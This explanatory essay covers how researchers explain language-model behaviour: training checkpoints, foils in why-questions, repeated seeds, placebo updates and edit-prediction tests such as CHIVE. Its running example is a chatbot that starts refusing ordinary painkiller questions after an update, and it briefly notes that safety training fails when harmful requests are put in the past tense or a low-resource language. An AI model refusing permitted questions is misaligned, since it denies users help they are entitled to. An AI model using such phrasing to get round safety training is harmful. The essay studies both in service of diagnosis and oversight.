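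A structure that helped when it first formed may later become irrelevant. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on an artificial task in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* Cutting the direct connection between the first layer's heads and the output reduced final accuracy by only 0.01%. Making the same cut at earlier checkpoints showed that these heads had once helped lower the loss directly.

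Trott's *How a model got its weights* describes the same kind of test for words with several meanings, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In a small model, certain heads began to attend to the word that settles the meaning just as the model started to tell the meanings apart. Trott and a co-author disabled these heads at every checkpoint. This did no damage early in training, when the model could not yet tell the meanings apart, but it weakened that ability later. It never removed the ability completely, and in larger models other heads partly compensated.

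Saphra's strongest case is about grammar in BERT, a model that fills in blanked-out words. Some of its attention heads link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its subject. Her *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* sorts the evidence on whether this structure matters, including the results of *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), which she wrote with Angelica Chen and others.

| Evidence | Finished models | During training |
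|---|---|---|
| Observation | The heads' links match the grammar | The structure appears abruptly at about step 20,000, and scores on BLiMP's grammar tests jump straight afterwards |
| Correlation | No clear relation to grammar scores or loss across 25 models | – |
| Intervention | Removing these heads does more damage than removing others | Suppressing the structure keeps grammar scores low, and promoting it makes both appear earlier |

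Researchers could have dismissed the structure based on the 25 finished models, but Saphra suggests that these models may have differed too little in it to show an effect. The interventions during training are much more informative, because changing when the structure appeared also changed when the grammatical ability appeared. In the same study, suppressing the structure only briefly at the start of training improved the model. As with ResNet-50, researchers who claim that a structure helps or harms need to specify when in training it does so.

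### Memorising against generalising

What a model learns during training also depends on its data. A model trained only on sentences like "The keys are on the table" could learn either that a verb agrees with the head noun of its subject (the hierarchical rule) or that it agrees with the last noun before it (the surface rule). "The keys to the cabinet are" fits only the hierarchical rule. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained models on data of varying grammatical complexity and found that the mix determined whether they learned hierarchical rules or surface shortcuts.

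Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, offer a formula for a similar competition, and suggest that it might extend to the case of grammar. In one of their tasks, each training sequence is a series of balls drawn from one of D urns, and a small transformer has to predict the next ball. They compare it with two ideal strategies:

- The memorising predictor, M, knows the contents of all D urns. It works out which of them could have produced the balls so far.
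- The generalising predictor, G, ignores the known urns. It counts the balls of each colour, adds one to each count and converts the counts into probabilities.

Suppose there are two colours and two training urns, one 90% red and the other 10% red. After two red balls, M gives red a probability of 89%, and G gives it 75%. M does better on the training urns. But if the balls come from a new urn that is 60% red, M's probability of red will eventually approach 90%, while G's will approach the correct 60%.

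With a moderate number of urns, the transformer first behaves like G and later like M. This is odd at first sight, because M has the lower training loss from the beginning. Wurgaft and colleagues explain it by treating training as if it were weighing up the two predictors. The logarithm of the odds of M against G after N training steps is

η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − C, where C = ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

ΔL is G's average loss on the training tasks minus M's. A predictor with an average loss of L gives n examples a probability of e^(−nL), so each example shifts the log-odds towards M by ΔL. A network learns less from each example than an ideal learner would, and less from later examples than from earlier ones. The formula therefore replaces the number of steps with an effective number of examples, γ N^(1−α), where α describes how the loss falls during training and γ sets the scale.

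C is the penalty for M's greater complexity. K_M and K_G are the lengths in bits of the shortest programs for M and G. Nobody can compute these exactly, so the researchers compress each predictor's code and data and use the size of the smallest file. M needs a table of every urn, so K_M grows with D. The exponent β determines how heavily the network penalises extra length. The transformer's prediction should then be a weighted average of the two predictors, with a weight of 1 / (1 + e^(−η)) on M.

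The transition comes where η is zero:

N* = [C / (γ ΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

With the invented values α = 0.5, γ = 2, ΔL = 0.05 and C = 20, this gives (20 / 0.1)² = 40,000 steps.

| Training steps | γ N^(1−α) ΔL | η | Weight on M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | −10 | Less than 0.01% |
| 36,100 | 19 | −1 | 27% |
| 40,000 | 20 | 0 | 50% |
| 44,100 | 21 | 1 | 73% |
| 90,000 | 30 | 10 | More than 99.99% |

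M's advantage builds up from the start of training, with no special event at step 40,000, but behaviour changes most between about 30,000 and 50,000 steps, where the weight on M rises from 6% to 91%. Adding more urns delays the change, because M's table gets longer and its advantage in loss shrinks. If C rises to 30 and ΔL falls to 0.04, the transition moves to about 141,000 steps. The transition may never happen if the two predictors become almost equally good on the training tasks.

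Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on urns, linear regression and a classification task, with 4 to 4,096 training tasks. In each setting, they fitted only α, β and γ on 80% of the combinations of N and D and kept the rest for checking. The formula predicted the transformers' outputs very well, with an average R² of 0.97 for regression and an average rank correlation of 0.97 for urns (1 is perfect for both). It also correctly predicted that the time to the transition grows faster than the number of tasks, although the two longest runs departed from the predicted times.

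This is a rare case in which a theory of training predicts when one behaviour will replace another. But the transformers were tiny, and two strategies were enough to describe them after a short initial phase. A language model presumably has many more candidate strategies, and nobody can list them all and compress each one. The compressed size of a strategy may also be a poor guide to how easily a transformer learns it. The formula also describes training without identifying the structures that implement M or G.

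### Where selection ends and constraint begins

M's lower loss is a selection cause, and it explains why the transformer memorises at 90,000 steps rather than generalising. We know from the intermediate checkpoints that the same transformer could generalise, because it did so earlier. Someone with only the final checkpoint would have to argue that the foil was possible.

At 10,000 steps the loss already favours M, but the transformer behaves like G. The complexity of M acts like a constraint cause that depends on the length of training, since the transformer can't reach M within 10,000 steps but can within 90,000. The formula, however, contains no such barrier and treats simplicity as a preference that enough evidence can outweigh, which seems closer to selection. The same numbers fit both a process that penalises complex solutions and one that takes a long time to build them.

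Varying the loss gap and the complexity penalty separately, as in the test with the four Welsh assistants, would at least show how much each contributes. Wurgaft and colleagues came close to varying the penalty alone when they widened part of the network. Wider networks memorised more and had a smaller fitted penalty β.

The checkpoints at 10,000 and 90,000 steps come from the same run, so ΔL and C are the same for both and only N differs. The later checkpoint memorises because it has had more training, and ΔL and C explain why more training has that effect.

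### The case for studying finished models

Many questions about a model don't concern its training. A company that only wants to stop dangerous answers can work from the current checkpoint. Saphra accepts that researchers can establish some things from a finished model alone, such as which units respond to which properties of a text. Biderman and colleagues grant that explaining a particular output is useful to companies that have to vouch for a product, but consider such explanations scientifically limited.

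Some research models, such as Pythia and MultiBERTs, come with intermediate checkpoints, but Saphra told Quanta Magazine that companies rarely release them, even when they give some access to a model's internals. She also said that outsiders can hardly ever compare several training runs of a large model. For most models in wide use, only the developers could follow her advice.

Interventions on a finished model also take less compute. Activation patching needs only a few runs of the model, while changing when a structure emerges means training the model again. Wurgaft and colleagues needed 10 million training steps to observe the transition with 512 urns, in a network whose internal states consist of only 64 numbers. Nobody could do this routinely for a large chatbot, although comparing checkpoints from a short fine-tuning run is much more manageable.

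Saphra replies that interventions on a finished model can mislead. A structure that the model no longer uses for the task in question may still be entangled with the rest of the network, so removing it does damage anyway. This is a good objection to inferring a structure's function from the damage, but a weaker one when a developer wants to know whether deleting the structure is safe, because the damage shows that it isn't, whatever the cause.

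The dispute is partly about which foil matters. A researcher may need only the finished model to explain why it refuses a prompt rather than answering it, but intervening on the final weights can't settle why training produced a model that refuses rather than one that answers. Saphra goes further, saying in the Quanta interview that without a model's origins "you don't understand why anything works". But someone can understand how an induction head completes "The Dursleys" without knowing that it formed after 2.5 billion tokens.

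Developers who need to make a model safe quickly have the strongest practical reason to work on the finished model. Biderman and colleagues accept that patching finished models is often necessary, but blame the habit for many recurring failures. For example, safety training can fail when a user phrases a harmful request in the past tense or in a language with little training data. Biderman and colleagues may be right that better training would prevent such failures. To show this, researchers would have to train a comparable model in which the problem never develops and check that it refuses the same requests.

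## What it takes to show that a proposed cause is the right one

Suppose two teams investigate why the painkiller chatbot started refusing. One team blames fifty documents in the new training data, and the other blames a change in the network's last layers. These explanations are compatible, because the documents may have caused the change in the layers. But they could both be wrong, for instance if any update of that length would have raised the refusal rate. Neither answer helps much if the person who asked wanted to know why the chatbot refuses instead of giving general advice.

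### Which foil the questioner has in mind

The bank robber Willie Sutton explained that he robbed banks because that was where the money was. *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) uses his answer as an example of a misread foil. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leaving them alone.

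To study how people infer an unstated foil, Besch and Gerstenberg gave 200 people 15 short scenarios. In one, a room is hot, Frank would like it cooler, and the air conditioning would work better than the window, yet Sally opens the window. One group read the question "Why did Sally open the window?" and chose which of three contrasts the questioner meant. Of the three groups that didn't see the question, one judged what could happen next before learning what Sally did, another judged which alternative was closest to what happened, and the third judged what could have happened instead.

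The last group's judgements predicted the choice of foil best, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could happen next. So people seem to reconstruct the foil with hindsight. Once they know that Sally acted, they wonder why she didn't turn on the air conditioning, even if they had expected Frank to do something. The judgements made before and after the outcome were closely correlated (0.86), so the study can't separate them completely.

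Besch and Gerstenberg then gave the same tasks to four language models, 50 times per scenario. Llama 3.1 70B's most frequent choice of foil matched people's in 12 of the 15 scenarios, GPT-5.2's in 10, Mistral 7B's in 6 and Qwen2.5 7B's in 5. Guessing would match about 5. The models' judgements of what could have happened instead were also poor predictors of the foils they chose. Newer models may do better, but Besch and Gerstenberg advise stating the foil when asking a chatbot a why-question.

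The scenarios were all about people's actions, and participants picked from a ready-made list. Nobody has shown that developers who ask "Why does the chatbot refuse?" choose a foil in the same way. Adding a few words to state the foil would make clear whether they mean "rather than answer", "rather than refuse more politely" or "rather than do what the previous version did".

### Another question or an unstable answer?

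The explanation may change with the foil, even when the foil is explicit. Suppose the attribution score of "mild" has fallen by 0.8 since the January version of a chatbot but by 0.3 since the March version. These answers don't conflict, because they compare the current version with different earlier ones. Together they imply that the score fell by 0.5 between January and March. Whenever an explanation is calculated by subtracting one model's score from another's, switching the reference model changes the answer by the difference between the two reference models' scores.

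Sometimes, though, a reference model is used only to help answer a question about another model. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing some of it at each step. Such models can copy parts of their training images, and *JaRS* (Mahajan, Nandan and colleagues, 2026) looks for the copied pixels. Where a model has memorised a region, its estimate of a clean pixel hardly depends on the noisy pixel it started from. The same is true of a plain wall or a clear sky, where the model averages over so many pixels that each one counts for little. An earlier method by Kim and Lee therefore maps this dependence again with a less trained checkpoint as the reference and subtracts the second map from the first. The reference should treat walls and skies in the same way but not have memorised anything yet.

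To test this on a case with a known answer, Mahajan and colleagues trained a model on 70,000 photographs of faces. They stamped a watermark on 10% of them and included 20 other photographs 100 times each. They trained the model for 200,000 steps and used five earlier checkpoints as reference models. The table shows the results for a simple comparison, the squared difference between two models' noise estimates.

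| Reference checkpoint | Detecting memorised images | Locating copied areas, all images | Locating copied areas, watermarked images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 5,000 | 0.839 | 0.523 | 0.376 |
| Step 20,000 | 0.903 | 0.482 | 0.461 |
| Step 50,000 | 0.917 | 0.434 | 0.477 |
| Step 100,000 | 0.932 | 0.409 | 0.511 |
| Step 150,000 | 0.943 | 0.402 | 0.539 |

A detection score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The other two columns give the average overlap between the marked area and the copied area, where 1 is also perfect.

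The checkpoint from step 150,000 is the best reference for detecting memorised images. It is the worst for locating the copied areas across all images, which include ordinary pictures and copies of whole photographs, but the best for locating them on watermarked images alone. That last result depends on the formula used. Kim and Lee's main method, which compares how sensitive the two models are to noise, does worst on the same watermarked images with this checkpoint (0.243) and best with the one from step 20,000 (0.503). Kim and Lee had warned that a reference model can be too early to have learned how ordinary images look, or so late that it has begun to memorise. In the second case, subtraction removes the memorisation they are looking for, because both models share it.

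The copied pixels are in the same place whichever checkpoint serves as the reference, so any disagreement between reference checkpoints is measurement error. Mahajan and colleagues avoid using a reference model by adding up the weights of all the noisy pixels that go into an estimate. If the model averages over 100 pixels, each has a weight of only 0.01, but the weights still add up to 1. In a memorised region, they add up to much less. On all images, this method scored 0.869, against 0.666 for the best checkpoint comparison. Part of that gap came from the noise level at which they compared the checkpoints. After they tuned both methods in the same way, the scores were 0.928 and 0.872.

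The same distinction applies to comparing chatbots. If a developer asks why the chatbot refuses now when the March version did not, the March version is the foil, and a different answer with the January version is no objection. But when the question is which layers handle refusals, an earlier version is only a tool for finding them, and the answer should stay the same with a different reference. There is some evidence that answers can be this stable in language models. Minder, Slocum and colleagues could still read the traces in narrowly fine-tuned models when they used an earlier reference model. When Tan and colleagues switched to other contrast tokens, most of the highest-scoring input tokens stayed the same.

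### Three runs with nearly the same loss

Even when the foil is clearly stated, a proposed cause can match a difference by coincidence. Akbar (2026), in *ATMA*, trained a language model with 378 million weights three times on texts of 2,048 tokens. The three runs ended with almost the same loss on texts of that length, but the models were very different on texts 128 times as long.

| Graphics card | Sequences processed at once | Loss at 2K tokens | Loss at 256K tokens |
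|---|---|---|---|
| L40S | 16 | 2.8126 | 10.77 |
| L40S | 4 | 2.8128 | 9.90 |
| L4 | 4 | 2.8160 | 4.07 |

A gap of 6.7 in loss means the third model typically gave the correct token about 800 times as much probability as the first did. A loss of 10.77 is roughly what an untrained model would score, since another model with the same tokenizer began training at 10.83.

Akbar noticed the gap after switching to a different type of graphics card, but treats it as variation between checkpoints and doesn't claim that the card caused it. Akbar had not recorded a common random seed for the three runs, so they may have differed in their starting weights as well as their hardware. Retesting the checkpoints with two versions of the software made no difference, and neither batch size nor controlled tests on short texts explained the gap.

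Akbar even located the difference within the network by adding small disturbances to the internal states and measuring how much each layer amplified them. In the first model, a middle layer multiplied a disturbance by 1.02 on short texts and by 1.38 on the longest ones. A team studying graphics cards could easily have reported this as the card's effect on the network. The amplification is real, but finding it doesn't explain why it occurs in one checkpoint and not in another.

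The three runs had almost the same training loss, so the loss can't explain why they differ on longer texts, just as reward can't explain a difference between motives that earn the same reward. Successive checkpoints of a single run share their starting weights and most of their history, so they should vary less than Akbar's separate runs. But where the training data don't determine a behaviour, an update could change it by accident without a visible change in the usual loss curve.

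### Repeated seeds and placebo updates

One pair of runs cannot separate the effect of a treatment from such accidents. Let τ be the effect of the treatment on some measured outcome, and let u₁ and u₀ be the amounts by which the treated and untreated runs happen to deviate from their averages. The observed difference is

d = τ + u₁ − u₀

A researcher with two runs knows d but not the other three quantities. The difference d could come entirely from the effect or entirely from variation.

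Akbar's third run is weak evidence that the card caused the difference in loss. If the card had no effect, the L4 run would still have the lowest of the three losses a third of the time. The gap is large, but two runs on the same card are a poor guide to how much runs vary. If those two differ only by chance and losses follow a bell curve, chance alone would still produce a gap this large relative to their spread about 8% of the time.

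Another comparison in the same work is much more convincing. Akbar trained 20 pairs of models. The models in each pair differed only in whether they had an extra memory component, and each pair had its own combination of other settings. With one type of attention, memory improved retrieval from texts of 64,000 tokens in all 20 pairs, by 48 percentage points on average. If memory did nothing and the pairs were independent, all 20 would show an improvement about once in a million times. With another type of attention, memory helped in 11 of 20 pairs, close to the 10 expected by chance.

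The chatbot's developers could repeat the update from the same starting checkpoint with several seeds, which change the order of the examples and any other random choices. They could also run placebo updates, with the same length and settings but harmless documents in place of the fifty. Ciaperoni and colleagues list both precautions among their desiderata. The table gives invented refusal rates, in percent, for a chatbot that refused 10% of the time before the update.

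| Seed | Update with the documents | Placebo update | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 31 | 11 |
| 2 | 35 | 22 | 13 |
| 3 | 51 | 38 | 13 |
| 4 | 40 | 29 | 11 |
| Average | 42 | 30 | 12 |

The refusal rate rose by 32 points on average, but it also rose by 20 points with the placebo, so the documents account for only 12 points. Without the placebo, developers would have attributed the whole rise to the documents. And if they had done only one run of each kind, they might have compared 35% with the documents (seed 2) to 38% with the placebo (seed 3) and concluded that the documents make the chatbot refuse less.

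Comparing runs with the same seed removes much of the variation in this example. It may help less in practice, because different data can make two runs diverge even if they start out alike. Developers then need more runs. If the documents had no effect, every one of three real updates would have a higher refusal rate than every one of three placebos one time in 20, or one time in 252 with five of each. Developers can afford this many short fine-tuning runs, but not this many runs that train a large model from scratch.

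Training with repeated seeds shows whether adding these documents tends to raise the refusal rate. If this chatbot refuses a certain question and an otherwise identical one trained with another seed answers it, the seed explains the difference. The documents fail the difference condition because both chatbots were trained on them. Ilyas and Engstrom's method addresses the separate question of what the documents did in one particular run.

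### Predicting what an edit will do

A correct explanation should also predict results that nobody has yet observed. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, test explanations of single models in this way with a system called CHIVE:

1. The model under study answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, 30 times each.
2. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviours.
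3. An agent proposes causes and tests them in 5 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt, collects new answers and measures how much more or less often the behaviour occurs.
4. An independent judge scores how well the experiments support the resulting explanation.

For example, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing a function with two parameters called max and min. The function adds 2 to a random whole number from 0 to 9, so it returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers, typically 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the parameters a and b, only 1 of 30 answers was wrong. The error also appeared with the names upper and lower but not with multiplier and offset. Apparently, names that suggest a range misled the model. This is the method of near-identical inputs, with an agent looking for the pairs.

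Karvonen and colleagues score predictions only against the measured effects of the edits, without assuming that the written explanations are true. An edit counts as changing the behaviour if it moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if it moved the rate by at most 15. They leave out edits with effects in between. This makes it less likely that an edit is misclassified by chance, because the difference between two rates based on 30 answers each has a standard error of up to 13 points. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a later use of CHIVE on Qwen3.6-27B with only 10 answers per prompt. The standard error is then up to 22 points, so edits can more easily be misclassified.

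Karvonen and colleagues used these results to test three tools that read a model's internal states. An activation oracle answers questions about the states, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder lists the active features. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some tests it could also use one of the tools up to five times.

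None of the tools led to better predictions than reading the conversation alone, for either model studied (Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-8B). GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also predicted no better with the tools, and the result was the same after Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimising the prompts and settings. Yet the same kinds of tool had helped agents discover hidden behaviours in narrowly fine-tuned models, much as activation differences did in work by Minder, Slocum and colleagues.

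The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases. The agent had to guess the connection, and the tools misled it about as often as they helped.

This result isn't evidence against activation patching or steering, which Karvonen and colleagues excluded because an agent that can intervene could come close to running the experiment instead of predicting its outcome. On Anthropic's alignment blog, they add that most of the behaviours in their test were simple, whereas the company normally uses the tools they tested on complicated behaviour that is hard to check. They still think causal claims based on readings from these tools should count only as suggestive evidence until the tools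 pass a test like this one.

### Applying the test to an update

CHIVE compares prompts within one model, so a feature of the prompt can pass its tests without explaining what an update changed. Let r be the refusal rate, x a prompt and x′ the edited prompt. To explain the difference between two versions, an edit has to affect them differently:

effect on the difference = [r_post(x) − r_post(x′)] − [r_pre(x) − r_pre(x′)]

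Here are invented refusal rates for two questions about painkillers.

| Edit | New version | Old version | Effect on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the dose "400 mg" | 80% → 20% | 10% → 10% | 60 points |
| Remove the word "overdose" | 90% → 30% | 70% → 10% | 0 points |

Each edit lowers the new version's refusal rate by 60 points, so CHIVE would count both the word "overdose" and the dose as causes. But editing "overdose" lowers the old version's refusal rate just as much, so only the dose helps to explain why the new version refuses more often. Comparing an edit's effect across the two versions combines four refusal rates, so it needs more answers than measuring the effect in one version. With 30 answers per rate, the standard error of the comparison is up to 18 points.

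Editing prompts still wouldn't decide between the team that blames the fifty documents and the team that blames the last layers, because both could predict that removing the dose ends the refusals. Karvonen and colleagues exclude both kinds of explanation by defining an explanation as a claim about behaviour that prompt edits can test. A claim about documents has to predict what happens when developers train without them, and a claim about layers has to predict the effect of a patch. Either explanation adds something measurable only if it predicts these results better than someone who has read only the two versions' answers.

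### Asking the model itself

Karvonen and colleagues also used their experiments as data to train Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. Both models improved substantially, including on conversations from a new source. They also became better at predicting whether removing a hint from a question would change their answer, though the training had not included such hints. Training models to write full explanations gave weaker and mixed results. A Llama model trained on the same data predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour as well as Qwen3-8B did, so the improvement doesn't show that a model has special access to its own workings.

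Anyone who trains a model to explain itself faces the problem that the training changes the model. The explanations used as examples may no longer be true by the end. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested whether a trained model describes its old behaviour or its new one. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as "Hint: A", and recorded its answers. Then they trained it to predict how its answer would change without the hint, using the recorded answers as the truth. The training loss was

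loss = error in the explanations + λ × change in ordinary answers

The second part of the loss kept the model close to its old behaviour, although some answers still changed. Suppose the old checkpoint followed a hint and the trained model ignores it. Removing the hint would change the old checkpoint's answer but not the trained model's, so the correct explanation is different for each. When the two explanations differed, the trained model gave the one that fitted its current behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% for moral judgements that could depend on whether the user told the story in the first person, and 63% for refusals that could depend on the user's stated role. Guo and colleagues call this tendency introspective coupling. Without the second part of the loss, the explanations fitted the old checkpoint better than the trained model.

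Guo and colleagues also patched activations at many positions in the network and measured the effect on the model's answer and on its explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the second part of the loss, so the explanations seem to depend on many of the same internal states as the answers. Guo and colleagues don't claim that the model has complete access to its own computations. They think coupling arises when the explanations used in training stay close enough to the model's current behaviour, but a test with different learning rates gave some evidence against this.

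Coupling also occurred when other training changed the model's behaviour at the same time. This is promising for developers who update a chatbot often, but it doesn't cover a model whose training to explain itself ended before an update.

These models describe what they would do now, not what has changed. Developers could put the same question to both versions and look for different replies, but an error by either version can look like a change. Suppose they ask 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the correct replies differ between the versions for 100 of them, and each version is right 90% of the time, independently of the other. The replies will then differ for 82 of those 100 questions and for 162 of the remaining 900, so about two thirds of the apparent changes are false. To rule these out, the developers would have to run both versions on the edited prompts.
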